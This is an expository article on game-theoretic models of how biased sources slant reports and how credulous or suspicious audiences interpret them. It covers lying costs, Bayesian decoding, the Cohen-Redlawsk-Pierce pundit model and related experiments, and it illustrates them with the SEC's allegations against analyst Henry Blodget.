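# How sources distort information for audiences that believe them, and what the models predict about bias

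## Sources, reports and audiences: the basic ideas

Biased communication is reporting by someone who has a stake in what listeners do with the information. Researchers study what such a person chooses to report, how listeners interpret the report, and how far their beliefs end up from the truth. Game theorists, who analyse decisions whose results depend on what other people decide, built most of the models. Economists and political scientists have applied them to financial advice, advertising, lobbying, election campaigns and the news.

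A stock analyst is an example of a *source*, and the investors who read the analyst's ratings are the *audience*. Much of the literature calls them the "sender" and "receiver". The analyst studies a company, forms a view of where its share price is heading and publishes a rating, and investors then buy or stay away. If the analyst's employer also earns fees from the company, the analyst may gain when investors buy, whatever the share turns out to be worth. The *state* (x in the formulas) is the fact the investors want to know, which here is the future share price. The *evidence* (c) is what the analyst privately observes about the state, the *report* (m) is what the analyst publishes, and the *action* (y) is what the investors do after reading it.

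Outsiders seldom get to compare a source's evidence with its report, but they could in the case of Henry Blodget, who led research on Internet companies at the brokerage Merrill Lynch from 1999 to 2001. Merrill Lynch's analysts rated shares from 1 (buy) to 5 (sell). The SEC, the US securities regulator, alleged in its *Complaint* (2003) that Blodget gave no Internet share a 4 or a 5 in those three years. It also alleged that on 6 May 2001 he told a client by e-mail that the price of GoTo.com, a search-advertising company, was "overdone". Later that month, Merrill Lynch's published research kept the share at 2 for the coming year and 1 for the long term, and recommended it as attractive, while the firm's bankers were trying to win GoTo's business for a share offering. Blodget neither admitted nor denied these allegations, but he paid $4 million and accepted a permanent bar from the securities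 industry in a settlement that the SEC announced in April 2003.

### Three things called bias

People call an analyst like this "biased", and the word can mean at least three things which the models keep apart.

The *preference gap* (b) is the distance between the action the source would like and the action that is best for the audience. *Credulity, lies, and costly talk* (Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, 2007) uses the same form as most of the literature. The audience's payoff is −(y − x)², where y is its action and x is the state, so it does best when the two match. The source's payoff is −(y − (x + b))², so it would like the action to be higher by b. If a share will be worth $100 and b is 10, the analyst would like investors to act as though it will be worth $110.

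*Slant* is the difference between the report and the evidence, whether the source makes a false statement or selects what to mention. *Belief bias* is the average error in the audience's beliefs after they receive the reports. Suppose the analyst's evidence points to $100 and the analyst publishes $110. The slant is $10. An investor who accepts the figure overestimates by $10, while one who knows that this analyst always adds $10 subtracts it and makes no error.

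A source can have a preference gap, and even act on it, without causing any belief bias. This is the general result in the classic model, where everyone understands everyone else's motives. As Ottaviani and Squintani (2006) describe it in *Naive audience and communication bias*, the receiver undoes any bias in the message, and the conflict of interest only reduces how much information gets through. A source with a preference gap may also report honestly, because it expects to lose more from being discovered than it would gain from the distortion.

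Sobel (2019), in *Lying and Deception in Games*, distinguishes lying from deception. Whether a message is a lie depends on the accepted meaning of its words, and whether it deceives depends on how the audience interprets it, so either can occur without the other. Kartik and colleagues also distinguish false beliefs from imprecise ones. For example, a poker player who hides a hand leaves opponents uncertain but does not give them a false belief.

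These distinctions matter when interpreting data. Butters (2026), in *Where Are Analysts Most Optimistic on Ratings for S&P 500 Companies*, counted 12,840 analyst ratings on the large American companies in that index. Of these, 59.4% were Buy and only 4.9% Sell. This is weak evidence of slant, since the companies may have had good prospects and analysts may prefer to cover companies they like. It is no evidence about belief bias, which depends on how investors interpret a Buy rating. A junior analyst in Blodget's group told a client company that the ratings "range from 1-5, but we don't cover anything below a 3". Anyone who knew that would have understood a 3 to be the lowest rating in use.

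Slant is easier to measure in a laboratory, because the experimenter knows the evidence. In *Pinocchio's Pupil* (Wang, Spezio and Camerer, 2009), a sender saw a secret number from 1 to 5 and announced a number to a receiver, who then chose one. The receiver earned most by matching the secret number, while the sender earned most when the receiver's choice exceeded it by a known gap. In rounds with a positive gap, senders announced 1 only 8% of the time, whereas honest senders would have done so in about a fifth of rounds.

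### Evidence and Bayes' rule

To measure belief bias one needs a standard for what the audience ought to believe. The models take it from Bayes' rule, which gives the probability of a hypothesis after a new piece of evidence:

P(good | c) = P(c | good) × P(good) / P(c)

Here P(good | c) is the probability that the hypothesis "good" is true given evidence c, and P(c) is the overall probability of seeing c.

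Take a voter who is wondering about a candidate. The candidate is either good or bad for this voter, and before any news each has probability 1/2. One item of evidence then turns up. It can be favourable (+), neutral (0) or unfavourable (−), with these probabilities:

| Evidence (c) | Probability if good | Probability if bad | Probability overall | Belief in "good" afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
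| + | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.35 | 6/7 (about 0.86) |
| 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.30 | 1/2 |
| − | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0.35 | 1/7 (about 0.14) |

For the + row, the chance that the candidate is good and the item is + is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.30. The chance of seeing + is 0.30 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.35, so the chance that the candidate is good given a + is 0.30/0.35 = 6/7. A 0 is equally likely from either kind of candidate, so it doesn't change anyone's belief.

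If items arise independently given the candidate's type, their effects on the odds multiply. A + is six times as likely from a good candidate as from a bad one, so each + multiplies the odds that the candidate is good by six. Two + items raise the odds from 1:1 to 36:1, a belief of 36/37, while a + and a − cancel out.

A voter who uses the rule correctly can still be badly wrong, because a bad candidate produces a + one time in ten. But these errors balance, so honest reporting leaves no belief bias. Weighting the three beliefs in the table by how often each arises gives 0.35 × 6/7 + 0.30 × 1/2 + 0.35 × 1/7 = 1/2, which is how often the candidate is good.

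### Two ways of reading a report

Now suppose voters get the evidence through a pundit who wants the candidate to win. The pundit publishes + whenever the evidence is 0 and passes on + and − unchanged, so voters see + 65% of the time instead of 35%.

A *face-value* (or naive) audience treats the report as if it were the evidence itself. Its belief is 6/7 after a + and 1/7 after a −, so its average belief is 0.65 × 6/7 + 0.35 × 1/7, or about 0.61. The truth is 0.50, so the belief bias is about 0.11 in the candidate's favour.

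A *decoding* (or sophisticated) audience knows how the pundit chooses reports and applies Bayes' rule to the published report. These voters take + to mean "either + or 0". A good candidate yields one of those with probability 0.9 and a bad one with probability 0.4, so after a + they believe the candidate is good with probability 0.9/1.3 = 9/13, about 0.69. Their average belief is still 1/2, but the slant leaves them less informed because they can no longer tell good news from no news.

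Both kinds of reader appear in the GoTo correspondence. On the day Merrill Lynch began covering the share in January 2001, an institutional client asked Blodget what was interesting about it "except banking fees". Two months earlier, a junior analyst had worried about an imaginary couple, John and Mary Smith, who would lose their retirement savings by following a rating meant to please GoTo's management.

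The *naive share* (α) is the fraction of the audience that takes reports at face value, or the probability that a single reader does. Kartik and colleagues also allow for "partially naive" receivers, who suspect exaggeration but do not understand it correctly. They point out that the source's behaviour can change even if no one in the audience is naive, as long as the source believes that someone might be.

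Some models assume that audiences take reports at face value, partly for convenience. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (2025), in which a government and its opposition both slant the signals that citizens receive, uses the assumption to isolate the direct effect of propaganda, because citizens who discounted what they heard would add another layer of calculation. *Network-Induced Strategic Communication in Opinion Dynamics* (2026), which models people influencing one another across a social network, makes the assumption because full Bayesian inference in that setting is too hard for people, who treat messages as truthful instead. A persuader facing such people exaggerates until the report reaches the end of the scale. Neither reason shows how many real people take reports at face value, which is a question for experiments and field data.

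### Equilibrium and levels of reasoning

The voters above who decode the pundit's reports know the pundit's rule. For the models, we still need to explain how voters could know it and whether the pundit would keep following it once they did.

Game theorists usually look for an *equilibrium*, a situation in which each side's behaviour is its best response to the other's actual behaviour. In communication, this means that the audience's beliefs after each report follow from Bayes' rule, given what the source actually does, and that no other report would serve the source better, given those beliefs.

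The pundit's rule fails the test because decoding voters hold a belief of 9/13 after a + and 1/7 after a −. A pundit who cares only about raising support, and faces no penalty for a false report, would publish + even when the evidence is −. If the pundit always publishes +, decoding voters learn nothing from the report and stay at 1/2. Always publishing + is an equilibrium, provided that no other report would make voters think better of the candidate.

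Face-value voters do not fit the definition, because they do not respond to the source's actual behaviour. Ottaviani and Squintani handle this by fixing in advance the probability α that the receiver is naive. With probability 1 − α the receiver is strategic, and the sender does not know which type the receiver is. Only the sender and the strategic receiver must give best responses.

*Step-by-step reasoning*, also called level-k thinking, drops the requirement that people be right about each other. At level 0, a source tells the truth and an audience believes it. A level-1 source gives its best response to a level-0 audience, a level-1 audience to a level-1 source, a level-2 source to a level-1 audience, and so on. *Overcommunication and Bounded Rationality in Strategic Information Transmission Games* (Cai and Wang, 2003) works out the levels for a game in which the state is 1, 3, 5, 7 or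 9 with equal probability, the audience picks a whole number from 1 to 9, and the source wants that number to be 4 above the state.

| Level | Report when the state is 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | Action after a report of 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 | 1, 3, 5, 7, 9 |
| 1 | 5, 7, 9, 9, 9 | 1, 1, 1, 3, 7 |
| 2 | 9, 9, 9, 9, 9 | 5, 5, 5, 5, 5 |

The level-1 source adds 4 to the true state but cannot report above 9. The level-1 audience subtracts 4 from a report of 5 or 7. A report of 9 could have come from state 5, 7 or 9, so the audience picks the average, 7. The level-1 source never reports 1 or 3, and Cai and Wang assume that the audience would infer state 1 from either report. A report of 9 now produces the highest action, so the level-2 source always sends it. The level-2 audience learns nothing from it and chooses the average state, as an audience also does in this game's equilibrium.

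Models of many other games assume that level-0 players choose at random. Cai and Wang, following a 2003 paper by the economist Vincent Crawford, could not assume this here because random messages carry no information. The best response would be to ignore them, so the hierarchy would start at an equilibrium and players at higher levels would have no reason to behave differently. Cai and Wang also had some subjects who always told the truth and some who always believed what they heard.

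### Where the models come from

The theory has two roots in the early 1980s, which Kartik describes in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom studied sources that can withhold information but cannot lie, because the audience can verify their statements. Crawford and Sobel's *Strategic Information Transmission* (1982) studied *cheap talk*, meaning messages that cost nothing to send and cannot be checked. Both lines of work assumed fully strategic audiences. Models with naive receivers followed in the 2000s, partly because analysts' inflated ratings seemed to mislead some investors, which the earlier theory ruled out. Examples are Crawford's 2003 paper on announced intentions and the two articles by Ottaviani, Squintani and Kartik.

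In *The Effect of Biased Communications On Both Trusting and Suspicious Voters*, Cohen, Redlawsk and Pierce (2013) wanted to explain experiments in which bad news about a candidate strengthened a voter's support. They used a multi-agent influence diagram, a graph from artificial intelligence research that shows what each party knows, wants and decides, and that allows one party to be mistaken about another. Their biased pundit publishes an altered version of private evidence, expecting voters to trust it, and weighs the votes gained against the embarrassment of being caught. In the terms above, this pundit is a level-1 source, and their suspicious voter, who works out what such a pundit would do, is a level-1 audience. They did not look for an equilibrium because they saw "no particular reason to believe" that political discourse ever reaches one.

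## How a source chooses its report when it expects to be believed

Cohen and colleagues wrote the planning of their level-1 pundit down as a formula.

### The pundit's calculation

The pundit has a preferred political position, just as a voter does, and so has a view about how much support each candidate deserves. An item of evidence c about one candidate reaches the pundit privately. The pundit then works through these steps:

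1. Take a possible report m, which may or may not be the same as c.
2. Predict how much support y the voter would give the candidate after reading m and believing it.
3. Estimate from c, the real evidence, how well the candidate matches the pundit's own position. Call this match s, and judge the voter's support y in the light of it.
4. Subtract the reputational cost r(m, c) of publishing m when the evidence was c.
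5. Do the same for every other possible report, and publish the one with the highest result.

In symbols, the published report is

m*(c) = argmax over m of [ Σ P(y | m) × P(s | c) × u(s, y) − r(m, c) ]

"Argmax over m" is the m that makes the bracket largest, and the sum runs over every combination of s and y. P(y | m) is the probability that a voter who takes m at face value gives support y. P(s | c) is the probability of match s given the real evidence. The payoff u(s, y) is the pundit's satisfaction with support y for a candidate whose match is s. Cohen and colleagues assume that voters' satisfaction with their own votes follows the same function, so the pundit wants the voter to vote as the pundit would. They set the cost at zero for an accurate report and above zero for any other.

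Manipulation is possible because the voter's reaction depends on m, while the pundit's judgement of that reaction depends on c. One printed version of the formula makes the voter react to the report already published instead of the one under consideration, which must be a slip. Taken literally, it would fix the voter's reaction in advance, so the pundit would always choose the honest report, which carries the smallest penalty.

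Cohen and colleagues draw the problem as an influence diagram. Circles stand for things the pundit does not choose, such as the candidate's position and the evidence. A square stands for a decision, here the choice of the report m, and a diamond stands for a payoff. Arrows run from the candidate's position to the evidence, from the evidence to the reputational cost, and from the report to both the reputational cost and the voter's support. The cost, the support and the match all have arrows to the pundit's diamond.

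Arrows into a square instead show what the decision-maker knows when choosing, as *Networks of Influence Diagrams* (2014) explains. In *Reasoning about Causality in Games* (2023), a missing arrow means that the decision-maker does not know that variable's value. The pundit knows c but has to infer the candidate's real position from it. Cohen and colleagues take the voter's support from a separate diagram of a trusting voter and treat it as a fixed response in the pundit's problem.

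Cohen and colleagues also give a small numerical example of a trusting voter, which shows what the prediction in step 2 involves. The candidate is a good liberal with probability 0.29, a good conservative with probability 0.69, and an evil liberal or an evil conservative with probability 0.01 each. The news is that the candidate supports one of four things: the safety net, motherhood, guns or Cthulhu, a monster from H. P. Lovecraft's stories. Only evil candidates ever support Cthulhu. A voter's match with a candidate averages 5 for a candidate of the voter's own type and falls as low as −5. Bayes' rule gives these expected matches for voters who believe the news:

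| Reported support for | Good liberal voter | Good conservative voter |
|---|---|---|
| (no news) | 2.1 | 3.7 |
| Safety net | 4.5 | 0.6 |
| Motherhood | 2.1 | 3.9 |
| Guns | 0.8 | 4.7 |
| Cthulhu | −4.0 | −3.0 |

A pundit could damage the candidate among liberals by reporting a fondness for guns, but that would help the candidate among conservatives. The Cthulhu report would damage the candidate among both groups. Cohen and colleagues conjecture that deceptive sources who do not know their audience's politics will favour accusations of behaviour that nearly everyone dislikes, such as breaking a cultural norm, and these figures fit the conjecture. In the formula, only the term for lost reputation keeps the pundit from choosing the Cthulhu report every time.

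### Thresholds for distortion

The earlier example of a candidate who is equally likely to be good or bad shows how the cost restrains a source. Readers who take reports at face value believe the candidate is good with probability 6/7 after a +, 1/2 after a 0 and 1/7 after a −. Suppose the source always wants support to be low and gains g for each unit by which belief falls, so that moving a reader from certainty that the candidate is good to certainty that the candidate is bad would be worth g.

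Replacing + with 0, or 0 with −, is a distortion of one step and costs r. Replacing + with − is two steps and costs 4r. Each step lowers a believing reader's estimate by 5/14, or 0.357, so the source's net gains compared with an honest report are:

| Evidence | Report + | Report 0 | Report − |
|---|---|---|---|
| + | 0 | 0.357g − r | 0.714g − 4r |
| 0 | −0.357g − r | 0 | 0.357g − r |
| − | −0.714g − 4r | −0.357g − r | 0 |

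When the evidence is +, reporting 0 beats honesty if r is below 0.357g. Going the further step to − brings in another 0.357g but costs another 3r, so it pays only if r is below 0.357g/3, or 0.119g. When the evidence is 0, the source reports − if r is below 0.357g. Evidence of − already suits the source, which publishes it unchanged at any cost. That leaves three patterns of reporting:

| Reputational cost | + becomes | 0 becomes | − becomes | Average belief of face-value readers |
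|---|---|---|---|---|
| r above 0.357g | + | 0 | − | 0.500 |
| r from 0.119g to 0.357g | 0 | − | − | 0.268 |
| r below 0.119g | − | − | − | 0.143 |

In the middle row, the source publishes 0 when the evidence is + (35% of the time) and − otherwise. The average belief of face-value readers is 0.35 × 1/2 + 0.65 × 1/7 = 0.175 + 0.093 = 0.268. The candidate is good half the time, so the belief bias is 0.268 − 0.5 = −0.232.

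Readers who know the rule correct for it. They take a report of 0 to mean +, and believe "good" with probability 6/7. They take a report of − to mean either 0 or −, which a good candidate produces with probability 0.4 and a bad one with probability 0.9, so they believe "good" with probability 0.4/1.3 = 4/13. Their average belief is 0.35 × 6/7 + 0.65 × 4/13 = 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.50, which is correct.

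This source distorts only the evidence that goes against its agenda, so it reports unfavourable items accurately and waters down favourable ones. If it shades favourable items down by one step, it never reports a +. A source that favoured the candidate would do the reverse. The SEC alleged this kind of mismatch between evidence and reports over GoTo. But regulators look for such mismatches, so one case is weak evidence of how common they are.

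The thresholds also depend on readers' prior beliefs. Suppose readers give the candidate a 90% chance of being good. If they believe the report, their belief becomes 0.98 after a +, 0.90 after a 0 and 0.60 after a −. Replacing + with 0 lowers their belief by only 0.08, while replacing 0 with − lowers it by 0.30. When r is 0.2g, the source reports good news honestly but turns empty news into bad news. If readers had started at 50%, with the same r, the source would have distorted both.

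### How the shape of the cost matters

In the example, a two-step distortion costs four times as much as a one-step distortion. This cost is *convex*, meaning that each further step costs more than the one before, and this convexity produces the middle row. Other assumptions lead to different reporting.

Suppose any false report lowers the source's payoff by F, however false it is. When the evidence is +, reporting − gains the source 0.714g before subtracting F, and reporting 0 gains only 0.357g, so a source that lies about + evidence reports −. If F is between 0.357g and 0.714g, the source lies only when the evidence is +. Its readers then see − 70% of the time and 0 the rest of the time, so face-value readers average 0.70 × 1/7 + 0.30 × 1/2 = 0.25.

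This source is honest 65% of the time, compared with 35% for the shading source, which was honest only when the evidence was already −. Yet readers who know the rule learn nothing from this source, though they learned something from the shading source. It reports − when the evidence is either + or −, and good and bad candidates each produce one of those with probability 0.7. A 0 was never informative. The exact cancellation comes from the symmetry of the example, but in general the frequency of lies is a poor measure of how much information readers lose.

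With a linear cost of r per step, the gain and the cost both grow in proportion to the distortion. The source therefore either always reports honestly, if r exceeds 0.357g, or always reports −, if r is lower.

Suppose a source reports a number on a scale and gains g for each unit it shifts the report toward the end it prefers. If a shift of d costs kd², the source shades every report by the same amount, g/(2k), or as far as the scale allows. If any shift costs a fixed F, the source distorts only when the evidence is more than F/g from its preferred end, and then it reports that end. It lies less often than under the quadratic cost, but its lies are larger and conceal the evidence least favorable to it.

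*Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* defends its assumption that lying costs are convex with an example in which the chance of detection is fixed and the penalty grows more than proportionally with the size of the misreport. If the public treated every proven falsehood alike, the cost would be closer to fixed. Cohen and colleagues allow either, since they require only that a false report cost more than an accurate one.

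Some experiments on lying look more like the fixed-cost case. *On the heterogeneity of people's (dis)honest behavior along two dimensions* (2017) models the cost of a lie as independent of its size, and so predicts that nobody will merely stretch the truth. Fewer than 5% of the subjects in its experiment did. In *Lying Aversion and the Size of the Lie* (Gneezy, Kajackaite and Sobel, 2018), people drew a number at random and were paid according to the number they reported. The most common lie was to report the highest number, though some people lied by reporting a lower one.

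These partial lies need not mean that bigger lies cost more. Gneezy and colleagues found more of them when the experimenter could not observe the number drawn than when the experimenter could verify it. A cost that depended only on the size of the lie would not explain that difference, but a wish to appear honest would, because the highest number is the most suspicious report when nobody can check. Khalmetski and Sliwka, in *Disguising Lies*, model this motive with a fixed cost of lying and a dislike of looking like a liar. In their model, people with low lying costs spread their reports over several of the highest numbers. The pundit who expects to be believed has no need to disguise his lies this way. Nobody in these experiments was persuaded to act on a false report either, so they are evidence about the cost of lying but not about the gain from it.

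Oey and Vul (2022), in *Inferring truth from lies*, varied the effort needed to distort a report. Students saw how many of 100 marbles drawn from a jar were red, and tried to make an opponent over- or underestimate the number. They could change the colour of marbles in the display before sending it. In one version, each change took one click. In the other, the first change took one click, the second two, the third three, and so on, so that changing four marbles took ten clicks. Students shifted the count by about 7.4 marbles on average in the first version and 2.5 in the second.

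This agrees with the prediction that a convex cost restrains large distortions, but the convex cost was also higher for every lie of more than one marble, so the experiment does not separate the effect of the cost's shape from that of its level. The linear version is a harder test, because a sender who earned a point for every marble of error and expected to be believed should have changed either all the marbles or none. The average of 7.4 does not seem to fit that prediction. The students may have doubted that anyone would believe a report of 95 red marbles from a jar that both sides knew was half red.

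### Fixed agendas and wishes that depend on the truth

The source in the three-item example wants low support whatever it learns. Cohen and colleagues' pundit, by contrast, can want more support for a candidate after seeing evidence that the candidate is better than expected, because u(s, y) includes the match s.

A source with a preference gap b is also flexible, since its ideal action, x + b, rises with the truth. It reports c + b if its evidence c is exact, its readers take the report at face value, and distortion carries no penalty. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* adds that the source reports the top of the scale when c + b would exceed it. On a scale from 0 to 1 with b = 0.2, evidence of 0.3 becomes a report of 0.5, and everything above 0.8 becomes 1. With b = 1 or more, every report is 1. A fixed agenda therefore gives the same reports as a preference gap at least as long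 as the scale.

A source with a moderate gap has a reason for restraint that a source with a fixed agenda lacks. An analyst who wants investors to value a $100 share at $110 gains nothing by announcing $150, because believing investors would then pay more than even the analyst wants. Adding a cost of distortion reduces the slant further, by an amount that depends on its shape:

| Cost of a slant of d | Chosen slant for gap b | Chosen slant when b = 10 |
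|---|---|---|
| None | b | 10 |
| Convex, kd² | b/(1 + k) | 5 if k = 1, 2 if k = 4 |
| Linear, γd | b − γ/2, or 0 if γ is 2b or more | 8 if γ = 4, 0 if γ = 20 |
| Fixed, F | b if F is below b², otherwise 0 | 10 if F = 90, 0 if F = 110 |

Under the convex cost, the source always slants its report a little, because the cost of the first small distortion is close to zero. The source may report with no slant at all under either the linear or the fixed cost.

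Bhowmik, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Who Says What*, derive such a zone of honesty for people in a network. Each person wants to act in line with a shared state, shifted by a personal bias, and also wants to match what the neighbours do. One of them knows something about the state and reports it to a neighbour who will believe the report, at a cost of γ per unit of misstatement. Let d be the difference between the sender's own action and the action the sender expects from the neighbour, if the sender reports truthfully. The sender tells the exact truth as long as d is no larger in either direction than

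γ / (2σw)

where σ is the strength of the wish to match and w is how far the neighbour's action moves per unit of report. Outside this band the sender distorts in proportion to the excess, until the report reaches 0 or 1. With γ = 0.2 and σ = 1, the sender tolerates a difference of 0.2 if w is 0.5 and a difference of 0.4 if w is 0.25. The same cost can therefore keep a person honest with one neighbour and not with another.

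*Network-Induced Strategic Communication in Opinion Dynamics* (2026) models speakers who face no penalty for misreporting. Opinions run from −1 to 1, and each speaker wants the listeners' next opinions to equal the speaker's own. Listeners take the message at face value but give it limited weight, because they also keep part of their old opinion and hear other people. The speaker exaggerates to compensate. With one listener who gives the message a weight of 0.5, the speaker doubles the opinion before stating it. A speaker at 0.3 says 0.6. The listener's other influences average zero in expectation, so the listener's expected next opinion is 0.3.

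For a larger audience the exaggeration factor is

ξ = (sum of the listeners' weights) / (sum of the squares of those weights)

and the message is ξx, clipped at −1 and 1. At ξ = 2, everyone whose opinion lies beyond 0.5 in either direction sends the most extreme message available. Moderate opinions stay distinguishable in public while strong ones all look alike. In a simulation on the friendships among 34 members of a karate club, truthful messages led the members to agree on an opinion inside the scale. Clipped exaggeration, from the same starting opinions, drove them all to one end of it.

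The two network models make different predictions about unresponsive listeners because only Bhowmik and colleagues' model includes a cost. The model without one predicts that people exaggerate more to listeners who are hard to move, while Bhowmik and colleagues' formula gives a wider zone of honesty for those listeners. If d stays fixed, the formula makes exaggeration proportional to d/w − γ/(2σw²) when that expression is positive, and zero otherwise. With d = 0.4, γ = 0.2 and σ = 1, the sender is honest with a neighbour whose responsiveness w is 0.25 or less, exaggerates most when w is 0.5, and exaggerates less to more responsive neighbours because they need only a small push. Without the cost, the honest zone disappears and the least responsive listeners hear the greatest exaggeration, as the other model predicts.

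### What the source believes about its audience

The pundit's formula uses P(y | m), the pundit's forecast of how a voter will react, and does not depend on how voters actually react. In the three-item example with r = 0.2g, the source shades its report by one step whether its readers all take reports at face value or all decode them, but the belief bias is −0.232 in the first case and zero in the second.

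A source's slant depends on how much it expects to be believed. A source that expects its reports to move belief only half as far expects to gain half as much from each distortion, and becomes honest once r exceeds 0.179g instead of 0.357g. A source that expects its reports to have no effect on belief has no reason to distort them. Readers who become more sceptical without the source noticing therefore protect themselves but don't improve the reports that other people read.

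For a source that expects to be believed, it also makes no difference whether people punish false words or false beliefs. *Truth and Deception* (Bertomeu and Cheynel, 2026) distinguishes a *lying cost*, which grows with the distance between the report and an accurate one, from a *deception cost*, which grows with the error in the receiver's belief. Cohen and colleagues' reputational cost is a lying cost, since it depends only on m and c. But a reader who takes a precise report at face value ends up with a belief that matches it, so the two distances are the same. In Bertomeu and Cheynel's model, if the language and the sender's evidence are both exact, a sender who expects such a reader inflates the report by 1/(c + e), where c here is the weight on lying and e is the weight on deception, so only the sum of the weights matters. The two costs differ when readers correct for slant.

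The pundit model has several weaknesses. The most important is that Cohen and colleagues simply assume the reputational penalty. The size and shape of this penalty determine whether a source is honest, shades its report slightly or lies outright, so the model can fit almost any pattern of slant until someone measures the penalty independently.

The model also has only one source and one period. With one period, the pundit cannot first earn trust with accurate reports and exploit it later. *Competition in Costly Talk* (2021) has two senders with opposed interests who report on the same state, and whether a sender leans towards small lies or large ones depends on the shape of the opponent's cost.

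The pundit also never finds out that anyone doubts the reports. Suppose in the three-item example that r is 0.3g and the source discovers that its readers have worked out its one-step rule. The source now gains nothing by turning + into 0, because readers take 0 to mean +. An honest +, if they took it literally, would leave them with the same belief and spare the source the loss of 0.3g. But when the evidence is 0, the source has more reason than before to report −, because readers would take an honest 0 as good news and believe "good" with probability 6/7, compared with 4/13 after a −. A source that learned this would change part of its rule, and its readers would have to work out the new one.

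## How a suspicious audience reads a biased source

A reader who has worked out a pundit's rule can do better than take the report at face value, at least while the pundit still expects to be believed. Cohen and colleagues' suspicious voter repeats the pundit's calculation for every item of evidence the pundit might have received, and picks out the items that would have led to the published report. The voter then bases their belief on those items, weighted by how likely each one was.

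### Working back to the evidence

For a candidate who is either good or bad for the voter, the calculation is

P(good | m) = [ Σ P(good | c) × P(c) × P(m | c) ] / [ Σ P(c) × P(m | c) ]

Both sums run over every possible item c. P(c) is how often c arises, and P(m | c) is the probability that the pundit publishes m after seeing c. A voter who doesn't know the pundit's agenda averages P(m | c) over the agendas the pundit might have.

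The denominator is the overall probability of the report. Cohen and colleagues leave it out of their printed equation, and without it the results are not probabilities. In the three-item example, when the pundit who shades the evidence down by one step publishes a −, the numerator is 1/2 × 0.30 + 1/7 × 0.35 = 0.20 for "good" and 0.45 for "bad". These add up to 0.65 rather than 1, because this pundit publishes a − 65% of the time. Dividing 0.20 by 0.65 gives the correct belief in "good", 4/13.

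### Ignoring and discounting

If a pundit is equally likely to publish +, 0 or − whatever the evidence, the voter should keep their prior belief. The voter can also learn nothing about the candidate when no individual pundit reports at random. Suppose half of all pundits praise every candidate, the other half attack every candidate, and the voter cannot tell which kind is speaking. A + then arrives half of the time whether the evidence was +, 0 or −, so the voter learns only which side the pundit is on. No pundit in this example ever publishes a 0, so the condition in Cohen and colleagues' proposition is stricter than necessary. The chance of the report the voter received only has to be the same whatever the evidence.

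Many sources are partly reliable. Suppose a pundit reports the evidence accurately with probability a, and otherwise publishes one of the false reports, each equally likely. Cohen and colleagues conclude that the voter should average two beliefs, with weight a on the belief of someone who takes the report at face value and weight 1 − a on the prior belief. This is close but not exact. Once the missing division is back in place, and if all n possible items are equally likely beforehand, the weight on the face-value belief is

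a − (1 − a)/(n − 1)

With a = 0.8 and three items, the weight is 0.7, which is lower than a because some correct reports are lucky guesses. A pundit who passes on the evidence 70% of the time, and otherwise picks one of the three reports blindly, is right 80% of the time, because a third of the blind picks happen to match the evidence, but those matches carry no information. The weight does equal a if the pundit instead passes on the evidence with probability a and otherwise draws a report at random, with the same frequencies as the evidence.

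When some items are rarer than others, the weight also depends on which item is reported. With an accuracy of 0.8 and three possible reports, the voter should give the face-value belief a weight of 0.71 if the reported item occurs 35% of the time. If it occurs 1% of the time, the weight should be only 0.07, because nearly all reports of something that rare are errors.

Noor and Yang (2026), in *Belief Updating Without Complete Trust*, derive a general version of this from conditions on how people's choices should respond to information. They start with a set of conditions that together amount to Bayes' rule and then drop one, which they call Homogeneity. It requires that making a message rarer by the same factor in every state should not change what a person concludes from it. Someone who satisfies all the other conditions behaves like a Bayesian who puts probability τ on the process that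 the source describes and 1 − τ on some alternative process. After a message m, the person's trust in the description becomes

τ × S(m) / [τ × S(m) + (1 − τ) × A(m)]

where S(m) and A(m) are the probabilities of m under the stated process and the alternative. Trust rises only if the message was likelier under the stated process. In the example of the pundit who sometimes picks blindly, τ is 0.7 and A(m) is 1/3.

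Noor and Yang illustrate the idea with a text message from a sibling asking for money. If the sibling often texts, the request is probably genuine. If the sibling nearly always phones, the reader may suspect that the same message came from a scammer, even if this sibling is no less likely than one who often texts to do so only when in need.

They also consider a strategic sender who, much like the level-1 pundit, pretends to be truthful but always publishes the favourable report to influence readers who believe it. In the three-item example, suppose the voter thinks the source is honest with probability 0.8 and otherwise publishes + every time. After a +, the voter believes "good" with probability 0.68/0.96, or about 0.71, instead of 6/7. After a −, the voter can trust the report as fully as one from a source known to be honest, because a strategic sender would never have published it.

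Experiments support the link between trust and surprise. Noor and Yang cite one by Saeed (2026), in which subjects changed their beliefs less, on average, when the signal they saw was rarer in both states. Collins, Hahn and colleagues (2018), in *The Bi-directional Relationship between Source Characteristics and Message Content*, found that people lowered their opinion of a source that made an unexpected claim, and gave less weight to claims from sources they thought unreliable. In one of the models behind their experiments, by the philosophers Luc Bovens and Stephan Hartmann, a source either reports the truth or in effect flips a coin. Suppose a listener gives a claim a 10% chance of being true and the source a 50% chance of being reliable. If the source asserts the claim, the chance that the source is reliable falls to one in six (0.05/0.30), and the chance that the claim is true rises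 only to 25%.

*Rational vigilance of intentions and incentives guides learning from advice* (2025) shows in two preregistered experiments that people also discount advice when the adviser stands to gain. The researchers modelled an adviser who expects to be believed and cares about both their own payoff and the listener's. The listener knows this and reasons backward from the recommendation, as the suspicious voter does.

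In the first experiment, 626 American adults read about recommendations for a credit card, a house or a medicine. A stranger, a neighbour, a close friend or a romantic partner recommended the credit card and would earn a referral bonus of $0, $10, $100 or $1,000. Participants trusted the recommendation less as the bonus grew, but the bonus mattered less if they thought the adviser cared about them. Average ratings for the 16 combinations in each scenario correlated with the model's predictions at between 0.94 and 0.99.

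Those correlations are weaker evidence for the reasoning than they look, because a rule of thumb that subtracts the adviser's incentive from the adviser's perceived benevolence explained as much of the variation in individual ratings as the model did, about 32%. The model did better on one detail, how the effect of a larger bonus shrank as the adviser became more benevolent.

### Believing an ally

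Cohen and colleagues' third result is that when a pundit and a voter have the same preferences, and both know it, the voter can believe the pundit's report and do at least as well as by seeing the evidence directly. The pundit chose the report because its benefit, minus the reputational penalty, was at least as great as the benefit of an accurate report, which carries no penalty. Since the penalty cannot be negative, the voter's belief in the chosen report must serve the pundit at least as well as belief in an accurate one would have, and so must serve the voter at least as well too.

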